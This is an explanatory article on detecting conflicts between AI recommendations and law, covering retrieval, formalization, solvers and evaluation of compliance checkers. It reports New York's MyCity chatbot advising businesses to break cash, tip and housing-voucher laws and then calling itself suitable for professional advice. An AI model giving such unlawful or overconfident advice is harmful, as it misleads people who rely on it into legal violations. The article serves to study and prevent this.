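# Detecting and reporting conflicts between AI recommendations and the law

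## How an AI recommendation can conflict with the law

People and organisations ask AI systems what to do, and some now let those systems act on their behalf. In both cases the result can be unlawful. Conflict checking means comparing what an AI system proposes with the legal rules that apply to it, and telling somebody when they conflict. A recommendation here is any output that proposes an action, or an action the system is about to take itself. A rule is a requirement of a statute, regulation or other binding legal source that bears on the action. A conflict exists when carrying out the recommendation would break an applicable rule or leave a legal duty unmet.

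New York City provides a well-documented case. In October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams announced a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, the city's new portal for public services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city advertised it as a source of trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. Five months later, The Markup, a technology newsroom, published its investigation, *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The article, which the newsroom republished as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), quotes answers on housing, wages and consumer protection that would have led anyone who followed them to break the law.

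The chatbot answered "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free" and added that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. Section 20-840 of New York City's Administrative Code has required them to accept it since November 2020, with a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for a first violation. The chatbot also answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and Quartz, a business news site, got a similar reply. *Section 196-D* of the New York Labor Law, as published by the State Senate, prohibits employers from demanding, accepting or retaining any part of an employee's gratuities. Another answer was that landlords need not accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. New York City's guidance lists those vouchers among the lawful sources of income that the city's Human Rights Law protects. The replies also varied between users, as one reporter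 got the correct answer about vouchers while ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

The city left the chatbot online and added a warning against using its responses as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked whether the bot was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The city official Matthew Fraser described the business portal in testimony on citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). More than 19,000 people had queried the portal's chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026, Adams's successor Zohran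 Mamdani, looking for savings, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It is hard to establish whether any business broke the law by following the chatbot's advice.

A disclaimer leaves the checking to users, who asked the chatbot because they did not know the rule. The alternative is a checker, a component that compares the recommendation with the rules before anyone acts on it.

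### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and exceptions

The cash provision runs to about a page, and it contains all the basic legal vocabulary that a checker has to handle.

A prohibition forbids an act. For example, a food store or retail establishment may not refuse a consumer's cash or charge cash customers a higher price. An obligation requires an act, such as when a store that relies on a machine to turn cash into prepaid cards must post a sign telling customers what happens if the machine fails. Logically, each can be restated as the other, since a duty to accept cash is a ban on refusing it. In practice, they call for different evidence, because a prohibition is breached by doing something and an obligation by failing to act.

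The law permits some things without requiring them. Stores may refuse bills above $20, but a store that accepts fifties breaks no law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* page gives a newer example, from the penny shortage after the US Mint stopped making pennies in November 2025. A business may round a cash total down to the nearest nickel but does not have to. However, it may violate the cash rule if it refuses customers' pennies.

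An exception exempts some cases from a rule. The ban on refusing cash does not apply to a store with an on-site machine that loads cash onto a prepaid card, provided the machine charges no fee and requires a deposit of no more than one dollar. This exception has its own exception, which requires the store to accept cash while the machine is out of order. The chatbot's claim that no regulation existed was false, but a restaurant with a suitable, working machine could lawfully have followed its advice and refused cash.

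The other two rules also combine a general ban with exceptions. The tips provision does not apply to hat and coat checking, and it allows waiters to share tips with busboys. The voucher rule has two exceptions, which New York City sets out in its answers to landlords' questions. One covers a unit in a building where the owner or the owner's family lives, if the building houses no more than two families and the owner never advertised the unit publicly. The other covers a room in a unit where the owner or a family member lives. Neither exception applies if the unit receives public assistance. A checker that contains only the general ban will report lawful recommendations as conflicts. If it includes the exceptions but omits their conditions, it will fail to flag unlawful recommendations.

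### Four kinds of conflict

Three requirements for tobacco shops illustrate three of the ways a recommendation can conflict with the law. All three appear on an inspection checklist from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

- A forbidden act: the system recommends selling cigarettes to a customer of 19, when the minimum age is 21.
- An omitted duty: its plan for opening the shop leaves out the licence and complaint sign that must hang where all customers can see it.
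- A missing precondition: it recommends starting sales at a second location that has no tobacco licence of its own.
- A series of acts that are lawful singly but not together: it recommends that an art dealer sell one buyer four prints at €3,000 each without checking the buyer's identity.

*Directive (EU) 2015/849* (2015), the European Union's anti-money-laundering law, covers art traders when a transaction, or a series of linked transactions, amounts to €10,000 or more. Each of the art dealer's prints sells for well below that amount, but if the sales are linked, their total of €12,000 exceeds it and the dealer must identify customers.

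These conflicts differ in where a checker can find the evidence. The cigarette sale to a 19-year-old is visible in the recommendation itself, as long as the customer's age is known. The shop-opening plan doesn't mention a sign, so the checker needs a list of what the plan should include. The missing licence is a fact outside the recommendation, which may never mention it. A tool that reads one output at a time can catch the cigarette sale but will pass every sale of the prints, because detecting that conflict requires a record of earlier sales and some test of whether they belong together.

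### Three verdicts

A checker returns one of three verdicts: conflict, no conflict or undetermined. The third is necessary because a checker with only the first two would have to return one of them even when it lacked the means to decide, and whoever received that guess could not tell it from a finding.

A verdict can be undetermined because a fact is missing. If an owner asks about going cash-free without mentioning a card machine, there isn't enough information to answer, so the useful response is to ask about the machine.

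The other reason is that the law itself may be unsettled, as it now is for housing vouchers in New York. New York State, like the city, prohibits landlords from discriminating by source of income. On March 5, 2026, in *People of the State of New York v. Commons West, LLC*, a state appeals court held the state's provision facially unconstitutional (invalid in general, not just for the landlord in the case) to the extent that it forbids refusing tenants because they pay with Section 8 vouchers. According to the law firm Phillips Nizer (2026), the court reasoned that landlords who must accept the vouchers must also submit to government inspections of their property and records, and that this violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The state Attorney General announced an appeal on April 2. In August the Legal Aid Society (2026) and another legal services group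 filed a brief urging the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, to reverse.

Suppose that, while this appeal is pending, an AI system tells a landlord elsewhere in the state to turn away a Section 8 tenant. A check against the statute alone would find a conflict, while a check against the ruling alone would not. Reporting either result would overstate how settled the law is, so it is more useful to tell the landlord that the question is before the highest court. (The city's ban is in a separate law, though a landlord could try the same constitutional argument against it.) Law has established procedures for settling disputes about what it means, which Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) counts among the advantages of holding AI systems to law rather than to moral principles.

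An undetermined verdict therefore needs a reason attached, so that the reader knows whether to ask for a missing fact or consult a lawyer about an open point of law. A checker that returned this verdict for every hard case would make no errors on those cases, but it would be of little use.

A recommendation that doesn't conflict with the law can still be unwise or unkind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to follow the law, describes legal compliance as a lower bound.

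### The parts of a checker

Most of the work comes before the comparison. Take the advice to a New York restaurant to stop accepting cash, and follow it through.

The checker must first find the rules that apply, which depend on the place, the type of business and the date. The place is easy to determine for a restaurant with one address but may be harder for an online service. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the servers, developer, deployer, user and people affected as possible grounds for deciding whose law governs. They add that somebody has to choose which areas of law the system should comply with.

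The next step is formalization, which translates legal text into logic or code that a computer can evaluate. Here the result might state that a food store that refuses cash is in violation unless it has a working machine of the right kind, with further conditions for large bills and internet orders. This translation involves interpretation. The code's definition of a food store covers any establishment that sells food or drink to the public for consumption on or off the premises, so it includes restaurants, although many people would not call a restaurant a food store.

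The checker then performs fact extraction, which turns documents, messages and records into the structured facts the rules refer to. For example, it might record that a business sells food to the public, plans to refuse cash and has no card machine. An error here is hard to catch because every later step treats the extracted facts as true.

A solver or a language model can then test whether the recommendation conflicts with the law. A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, while a language model reads the rule and the facts and gives a judgment. Kolt and colleagues distinguish two levels of assurance that a designer can aim for, formal guarantees and probabilistic specifications. A formal guarantee covers only what the designers put in, so a solver that works from a rule with a missing exception can reach the wrong verdict even though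 its logic is valid.

Finally, the checker reports any conflict or undetermined case to a person or back to the AI system in a message called a flag. A message reading only "possible legal issue" would meet this definition, but the restaurant owner needs to know that the city requires food stores to accept cash, that a qualifying machine would change the answer, and where to find the provision.

### Checking advice and checking actions

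The MyCity chatbot only gave advice, so a person had to act on it before any law could be broken. That leaves time for the checker to ask for a missing fact, a lawyer to review the flag, and the owner to decide not to act.

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, sends the payment or deletes the file itself. This leaves no interval between recommendation and action, so the check has to come before the step takes effect. A runtime monitor does this check by examining each event as it arises, and it can stop the event. It works from a trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls (the agent's commands to other software) and other events in one run of the agent. If a check can't determine whether advice conflicts with the law, that verdict can go to the reader. For an agent, somebody must have decided beforehand whether the action goes ahead in such a case.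 A fail-closed design refuses an action whenever the information needed to clear it is missing or malformed.

An AI agent can also use illegal means to carry out a lawful instruction, so checking the instruction is not enough. For example, "Clear out the old customer files" is a lawful order that an agent can execute unlawfully. The Lawfare proceedings define law-following AI as agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Benchmarks such as EU-Agent-Bench measure how often language-model agents take unlawful actions. AI systems are not currently legal persons with duties of their own, which complicates the question of who would be breaking the law. To get around this, Kolt and colleagues suggest holding the system to the rules that would apply if a human had done the same thing.

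### A request for erasure at a bank

A bank in the European Union uses an AI assistant to help its staff answer customer letters. A former customer, who closed her account two years ago, asks the bank to erase her personal data. Her file contains copies of her identity documents, her transaction records and her marketing preferences. The assistant recommends deleting all of it.

One of the two bodies of law that bear on the recommendation is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). Article 17, which Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, reproduces on its *Right of deletion* page, requires whoever controls personal data to erase it without undue delay on request if one of several grounds applies. For example, the data may no longer be necessary for the purpose for which the controller collected it, or the person may have withdrawn the consent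 on which the processing depended, with no other legal basis for it. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions, which include processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

The other is anti-money-laundering law. *Article 40* of Directive 2015/849 requires banks to keep the documents and information they need for customer due diligence (the checks that establish who their customers are), as well as the supporting evidence and records needed to identify transactions, for five years after the business relationship ends. They must then delete the personal data, unless national law provides otherwise. A member state may allow or require further retention for up to five more years if it has assessed that as necessary and proportionate.

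A directive is addressed to the member states, so the bank's own duty comes from the national law that implements it. In this example, that law keeps the Directive's five-year period and adds no extension. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 10, 2027, will bind banks directly. Its recitals describe the existing arrangement as fragmented along national lines. Its provision on records, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024), extends the list to the bank's written assessments of suspicious activity, whether or not they led to a report to the authorities.

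## Finding the rules that apply

The former customer asked the bank to erase her data, and the assistant recommended deleting the whole file. A checker that searches for law on erasure will find Article 17 of the GDPR. But it may miss the bank's duty to keep her identity documents and transaction records for five years, because that duty comes from anti-money-laundering law, and neither her letter nor the recommendation mentioned money laundering. The checker has to narrow the whole body of law to a short list of provisions that still includes this duty.

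### Jurisdiction, date, role, subject and rank

The retention duty comes from national law, so its length can differ between member states. If the customer had closed her account seven years ago, a bank in one country might have to delete her records while a bank in another still had to keep them. The checker therefore cannot determine the right verdict in such a case without the bank's country.

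A checker also needs the date. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists correct jurisdiction and date among the requirements of legal retrieval and describes systems that check both before they answer. A provision can be in force on a given day without applying to what happens that day, and *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) argues that retrieval systems should record this distinction. For example, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is in force but does not yet apply. A checker that searches EU law today could find the regulation's article on records and wrongly treat it as the source of the bank's current duty.

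Expired rules can also stay in the legal code. Michigan's unemployment law, for example, still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000 (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, 2026). Language models that answer from memory may also quote superseded text. In an example from *Legal-R1* (2026), a model without access to the legal texts reproduced an old version of an article of China's consumer protection law. The old version lacked the current clause on personal information.

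Sometimes a law's meaning changes while its text stays the same. The presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has had the same wording since 1988. But according to de Martim, the courts ruled in 1991 that people could be imprisoned after a conviction at second instance, required a final judgment in 2009, dropped that requirement in 2016 and restored it in 2019. A filter that compares versions of the text would miss all four decisions.

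The checker next filters rules by the role of whoever is acting. *GraphCompliance* (Chung, Ko and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of CloudX, which processes personal data on behalf of a retailer. Under the GDPR's definitions, this makes CloudX a processor and the retailer a controller, and the duty to erase in Article 17 falls on the controller. The checker has to work out CloudX's role from what the company does, because its name doesn't reveal it. The bank in our example is a controller, but because it is a bank, it also has an anti-money-laundering duty to keep the file. A bookshop that received the same letter would not have that duty.

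Designers can label each provision with its country and dates, then filter exactly on those labels. Filtering by subject is less exact because subjects have vaguer boundaries. A filter that is too broad lets irrelevant law through. Afane and colleagues found commercial research tools citing employment discrimination statutes in answer to questions about unemployment insurance. But a filter limited to data protection would be too narrow, because it would exclude the bank's retention duty.

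Finally, the checker has to consider the rank of each source, partly because the lowest-ranking sources often contain the details. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval on South Korean fire-safety law, which runs from acts through enforcement decrees and enforcement rules to technical standards. The acts state general principles and leave numerical thresholds to the lower levels, so a search of the acts alone would miss the thresholds. A higher source can also invalidate a lower one. De Martim argues that a system should return a provision together with any recorded ruling against it. A New York landlord asking about the state's ban on rejecting tenants because they use housing vouchers would need both.

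### Choosing rules in advance or searching for them

Lawyers can apply these filters once, choosing the provisions that bear on the system's task. The checker then tests every recommendation against all of them. This suits an assistant with a narrow job, such as answering customers' letters at one bank. Every check uses the same rules, and another lawyer can review the list for gaps. However, the list covers only the situations the lawyers foresaw, and somebody has to update it when the law changes.

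Lists of laws compiled by experts can have serious gaps, even in the experts' own field. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. Afane and colleagues compared it with the output of STARA, a statutory research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop. STARA reported 181 provisions that were not in the compilation. The researchers checked each one by hand and found that 135 were real provisions the attorneys had left out. Some used unusual wording, and others were in definitions or cross-references.

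The software can instead search a large legal corpus during each check, without relying on a list of rules prepared in advance. This can find provisions that nobody thought to list, but what it finds depends on how the software splits up the legal text, how it words the query and how many results it keeps.

### Retrieval step by step

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages for a language model to work from. The software splits the law into chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the query in the same way, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and often reranks them with a second model. It passes the top few to a language model or to a step that translates them into logic.

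Splitting a law into chunks can destroy the meaning of a provision. Article 150 of Brazil's constitution contains an item that reads, in part, "religious entities and temples of any cult". The words that forbid the government to tax these organisations come earlier in the article, so a search that returns only the item misses the rule. Retrievers also confuse documents with similar wording. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that they frequently pick chunks from the wrong document.

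*A Multi-Agent RAG Framework for Regulatory Compliance Checking of Software Requirements* (Das, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to prevent such losses when it prepares the text. A language model divides the regulation into units of meaning, replaces words like "it" with the nouns they stand for, marks cross-references, and keeps each exception with the statement it qualifies. At the checking stage, the system breaks a question into subqueries. For the bank, one subquery might be whether the customer can demand erasure, and another whether any law requires the bank to keep these documents. The system could find the retention duty through the second subquery.

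### Following cross-references

Some provisions are hard to find by similarity because they share few words with the question. Chae and colleagues give the example of a building owner who asks whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a status that brings extra fire-safety requirements. The fire decree defines a windowless floor but leaves the calculation of floor area to a decree under the Building Act. The second provision covers measuring buildings in general, so a search based on the question can easily miss it.

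The researchers built a citation graph in which each point is a provision and each link is a reference from one provision to another. Their method starts with an ordinary search, then gives a bonus to provisions that the top results cite. If a provision's similarity score is *S*, its new score is *S* + *βB*(1 − *S*), where *B* measures the support from its links and *β* sets the weight of that support. For the same link support, provisions with low initial scores gain the most. With *βB* at 0.5, a score of 0.2 rises to 0.6, while 0.9 rises only to 0.95. The method also shrinks the bonus for provisions that many others cite, such as the first article of an act.

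GraphCompliance converts a regulation into a policy graph of individual requirements, linked by hierarchy and cross-references. Each requirement has a subject, a condition, a constraint and a scope. A second graph represents the people, events and relations in each situation, with legal roles such as "processor" attached. The system then retrieves up to ten candidate requirements, adds the provisions they refer to or fall under, and scores how well each candidate fits the facts.

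Chung and colleagues illustrate the benefit of following references with an invented rule that controlled records must be deleted within 24 hours. A company that deletes an audit record after 36 hours appears to break the rule, but the checker follows the links and finds an exception for audit records. When the researchers switched off this step, the average Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, fell from 0.759 to 0.722 across three benchmarks. The benchmarks cover matching UK legislation to EU directives, identifying disclosures in privacy policies, and finding conflicting contract clauses. The result supports following references, but none of these tasks tests whether an action breaks the law.

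A citation graph would not link Article 17 to the bank's retention duty, because the article's exception for legal obligations doesn't name any particular law. A designer would have to add the link by hand or make the exception trigger a new search for laws that oblige the bank to keep records.

### ComplianceAgent in Canada and Quebec

A system can also classify texts correctly without retrieving the relevant provisions. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes ComplianceAgent, which assesses French-language texts against thirteen legal instruments, including Quebec's privacy statute, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the Paris Agreement and a Trois-Rivières planning by-law. A language model scores each text from 0 (grave violation) to 1 (full conformity), and the agent flags any text that scores 0.80 or below.

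The researchers tested the scoring on fifteen short statements by fictional governments. A language model wrote the statements, and the researchers labelled them as lawful or unlawful. In one of the unlawful statements, a government announces an embargo on all medicine exports to another country, including essential medicines for civilians. The agent classified all fifteen correctly, scoring the five lawful texts between 0.90 and 0.98 and the ten unlawful ones between 0 and 0.05. The scores were also stable when the researchers ran three of the texts five times each, with an average standard deviation of 0.03, below the limit of 0.10 they had set in advance. Because the test used only fifteen texts, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 80% to 100%.

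The agent scores every text against the same summary, whether the text concerns medicine exports or privacy. At startup, it retrieves the three chunks (out of 847) that best match the question "what are the key points of this document?" and has the model summarise them. It never searches the thirteen instruments for law that bears on the text it is scoring. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that a model may detect blunt violations without consulting the corpus, and they ran no comparison with retrieval switched off. They tested the search index separately, and the top three results for all five queries counted as relevant. But a result needed only one word from a list that included "droit" (law or right), which appears in most legal passages.

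### How often retrieval misses a provision

Afane and colleagues offer a more demanding test, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a US state's unemployment law contains a particular provision. They use the Department of Labor's compilation to measure a tool's recall (the share of existing provisions it reported) and precision (the share of its reports that were correct).

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
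|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Standard RAG | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| STARA | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions. Westlaw AI missed few, but mainly because it answered yes so often. STARA had 69 misses, and about a third came from two questions on which the wording of state laws varies widely. STARA's keyword filters, meant to save computing time, sometimes removed the relevant provision before it reached the language model. Other missed rules were in regulations or policy documents, which STARA did not search.

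These figures include both failures to find a provision and failures to understand it. Chae and colleagues measured only the search, using 876 real questions to South Korea's National Fire Agency and the provisions that officials cited in reply. Their best method placed 54.7% of the relevant provisions in the first ten results and 74.6% in the first fifty.

Results also depend on what counts as success. On the privacy-policy benchmark, GraphCompliance's ten candidates included at least one relevant requirement in 232 of 234 cases (99%), but they included only 91% of all the relevant requirements. The first measure would count a search for the bank as a success even if it found only Article 17. The benchmark's relevant requirements also came from an approximate mapping rather than expert annotation.

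### Why a missed rule is worse than a misread one

If a checker misreads a rule but cites the provision, a reviewer can open it and find the mistake. Afane and colleagues verified all 181 of STARA's disputed findings this way. If the checker never retrieves the rule, the reviewer has no citation to check.

Suppose the bank's checker retrieves only the right to erasure in Article 17. The customer has asked for deletion, and the bank no longer needs her data for its original purpose. The checker returns "no conflict", citing a real article and interpreting it correctly. The bank then deletes identity documents and transaction records that it had to keep for three more years. If the checker had also retrieved the retention duty, it would have returned "conflict" for those records.

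A missing exception, as in the audit-record example, usually causes a false alarm, in which the checker reports a lawful action as a conflict. Someone may then investigate and find the exception. A missing duty or prohibition causes a missed conflict, so there is no report to prompt an investigation.

A language model might detect that something is missing, but Chae and colleagues found that models do this unreliably. They gave five models a provision that depended on another, withheld the other one, and included "cannot be determined" as a possible answer. The models selected that answer between 43% and 72% of the time, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best. Further training on legal texts made the two models that received it less likely to select that answer. The bank's case is arguably harder, since Article 17 contains only a general hint that another law might matter.

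The risk of missing a rule grows with the number of provisions that apply. Suppose three provisions govern a case and the search finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of finding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so more than a quarter of checks would run with at least one rule missing. With ten provisions, the chance of finding them all falls to about 35%. To find all three in 95% of checks, the search would need to find each one about 98.3% of the time.

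In real searches, the chances of finding each provision are rarely independent. A search tends to find provisions in the same article together, which could raise the 73% to as much as 90%. If one provision pushes another off a short list of results, the figure could fall to 70%. In the bank's case, the right to erasure and its exception for legal obligations are both in Article 17, so the result depends mostly on whether the search also finds the retention duty. That duty concerns a different subject from the customer's letter, so 0.9 may be too high an estimate of the chance of finding it. The bank can avoid missing the duty by combining a fixed list, which loads the retention rules for every proposed deletion, with a search for anything the list leaves out.

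## Turning legal text into checkable rules

Suppose the bank's checker has found both the right to erasure and the duty to keep identity documents and transaction records for five years. A solver can't work with either provision until somebody translates it into formal rules, and a mistake in the translation affects every recommendation the checker tests afterwards.

### Coding the law by hand

People formalized laws by hand long before language models could help. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published much of the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a set of if-then rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. The program could work out whether someone was a British citizen from facts about their birth and parents.

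Statutes rarely state a rule and all its exceptions in one place, which makes them awkward to program. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that follows the way statutes are written. Its main example is section 121 of the US tax code, on profits from selling a home. The section's opening paragraph exempts taxpayers who owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and withdraw the exemption from anyone who already used it in the past two years. In most languages, a programmer would have to put the special cases first. In the Catala language, the code follows the statute paragraph by paragraph, and an exception can override an earlier general rule.

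Catala does this with default logic. A default has the form *a* : *b* / *c*, which means if *a* holds and nothing known contradicts *b*, then *c* follows. For the bank, *a* could be that the customer has asked for erasure on a valid ground, *b* that no law requires the bank to keep the data, and *c* that the bank must erase it. The retention duty contradicts *b*, so *c* does not follow for the records the duty covers.

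Coding a law this closely can expose errors in existing software. Merigoux and his coauthors found a bug in the official program that calculates French family benefits. But they limit their claims to areas such as taxes, benefits and pensions, where the law defines its terms precisely and leaves little to judgement.

### One provision as text and as a rule

The bank's retention duty looks simple enough to code. Reduced to identity documents, it reads:

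> A bank must keep a customer's identity documents for five years after the business relationship ends.

In SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, it might become:

```
(=> (and isIdentityDocument
         (< daysSinceRelationshipEnded 1826))
    (not deletionAllowed))
```

SMT-LIB puts each operator before the things it applies to, so `(=> x y)` means "if x, then y". The rule forbids the bank from deleting an identity document if the relationship ended fewer than 1,826 days ago.

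The coder had to make several choices that the text leaves open. Five years can contain one or two leap days, so the period lasts 1,826 or 1,827 days, and this rule sometimes allows deletion a day early. The relationship might end when the customer asks to close her account, when the bank closes it, or when the last payment clears. "Identity documents" might mean only the copy of her passport, or also the bank's notes on how it verified the passport.

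The coder also turned a duty to keep documents into a ban on deleting them. This works for checking a recommendation to delete, but it would not detect a bank that never copied the passport. After 1,826 days, the rule no longer forbids deletion but doesn't permit it either, so a solver would find both answers possible until the coder added a rule for that period.

### Formalization by language models

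A language model can draft such rules much faster than a person. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that checks chatbot answers against an organisation's written policies. The details and results below come from a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

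ARc first splits the document into passages. A language model then picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic. It declares the variables those statements need, giving each a type (such as a number or a yes-or-no value) and an English description, and then writes the rules. If a rule has faulty syntax, the software returns the error to the model to fix.

The software next combines the passages, merging variables with similar meanings and renaming those that share a name but mean different things. Errors here could prevent a rule from applying. For example, one passage may refer to the end of the relationship and another to the closure of the account. If the software keeps these as separate variables, a fact about one will not trigger a rule about the other.

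People can then review the result. ARc warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, lets them run test questions, and displays each rule either in SMT-LIB or in English sentences built from fixed templates. Reading every rule gives the strongest assurance but takes a long time. For example, one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

Language models easily drop exceptions that appear far from the general rule. An and colleagues found this in an airline's refund policy, which first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then later allows them in special cases, such as when the airline refused to let a passenger board. The model wrote both as unconditional rules. When the researchers tested a question from a passenger who had been refused boarding, ARc identified the two rules that contradicted each other. A reviewer could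 then write the exception into the general rule.

Another approach gives the model less freedom by having it fill in a template. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, describe NGAC-IR, which formalizes rules about who may see or change an organisation's records. The completed template states who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A conventional program then compiles it into a policy. The researchers tested this on 714 sentences from four public datasets. Every output compiled, compared with 95.5% when they did not force the model to keep to the template. They judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful to the original sentences, which means that 31 outputs compiled even though they were wrong.

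### Choosing a formal language

The choice of language determines which parts of a law the rules can express and what a computer can prove about them.

| Language | Well suited to | What the computer can guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB | Conditions involving numbers, dates and amounts | Whether a set of statements can all be true, and whether two rules are equivalent | The coder must write each exception into the rule it limits |
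| Datalog | Chains of relationships, such as approvals | A single result, in finite time, for any finite set of facts | Facts that are missing count as false |
| Answer sets | General rules with exceptions | All outcomes consistent with the rules and facts | There may be several outcomes |
| Lean | Almost any mathematical statement | That a proof is correct | Somebody has to produce the proof |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog to control AI agents because Datalog rules can follow a chain of events of any length and always produce a verdict. But Datalog treats missing facts as false. If the bank's database doesn't record that a file contains a passport, a Datalog rule would treat the file as containing none and might allow deletion. For the checker to return "undetermined" instead, the coder must write separate rules for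 missing information.

Answer sets handle exceptions more naturally, but they can allow several outcomes. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, used them to calculate airline baggage fees. The total could depend on which bag counted as the free one, and 94 of 300 queries had two or three possible outcomes. The researchers set the solver to choose the cheapest. That is reasonable for a baggage fee, but a legal checker that chose one outcome this way would be settling a question of interpretation, and it might be better to report "undetermined".

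Some languages can't express a condition that a rule needs. NGAC-IR exports its policies to software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that can't check conditions such as "after registration closes". The export keeps these conditions as comments, which have no effect, so a conditional permission becomes unconditional. Habib and colleagues therefore also tested a fail-closed version, which omits conditional permissions and so denies the requests that depend on them.

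### What ARc's 99% soundness measures

An and colleagues report that ARc exceeds 99% soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the system wrongly confirms a statement. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The statement was correct in 1,131 of these and not correct in 558. ARc wrongly confirmed ten of these 558, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

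This measure understates how often ARc's confirmations are wrong, because its denominator includes all the correct statements, which could never be wrongly confirmed. A checker that confirmed everything would score 67%, and one that confirmed nothing would score 100%. ARc confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 correct statements. Of the 179 statements it confirmed in total, about one in 18 was wrong.

| Method | Soundness | Share of correct statements confirmed | Share of confirmations that were right |
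|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% |
| One language-model judge, extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 92.7% |

The single judge confirmed almost four times as many correct statements as ARc did with three translations, and its confirmations were nearly as reliable. But it wrongly confirmed 49 statements, while ARc wrongly confirmed ten. An and colleagues argue that this difference justifies ARc's low confirmation rate, since a chatbot can revise an unconfirmed answer or pass it to a person, while a wrong approval can harm a customer. A bank might accept that reasoning for deletions, but at ARc's rate its staff would have to handle about six of every seven lawful recommendations themselves.

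These are the developer's own results on unpublished test data. The researchers created most of the incorrect answers through mechanical changes, such as removing a condition, and acknowledge that real errors may differ. The test also used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a separate case study on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human revision raised the share of correct statements confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong confirmations from two to none. This is encouraging, but only 18 of the 62 test statements were incorrect, and the researchers kept only about a third of the tests out of the revision process.

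Nair and colleagues at IBM tested the same general approach, though not ARc itself. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write the formal rules, then used four other models to extract the facts from each query. With the three larger models, the system calculated 94% to 100% of airline fees correctly, while models that read the policy directly got at most 38% right. But the system calculated only 31% of income tax bills correctly with each of the four models. This suggests that the errors came from the shared tax rules, because models of such different sizes would be unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their formal rules have gaps.

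The approach did not consistently help with a workplace conduct policy, where accuracy was above 90% with or without formal rules. Applying that policy depended on judging what its terms covered, which the language model had to do either way.

### Checking that every requirement has a rule

A reviewer can begin by checking for sentences in the legal text that produced no rule. The software can list these if it records which sentence each rule came from, as NGAC-IR does. The reviewer should also look for rules with no basis in the text, because language models sometimes add assumptions when they formalize legal text.

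A rule may cover only part of a sentence. The sentence on the bank's retention duty, for example, applies to both identity documents and transaction records. If a rule protected only the identity documents, a reviewer counting sentences would still mark that sentence as covered. The reviewer therefore has to count requirements instead.

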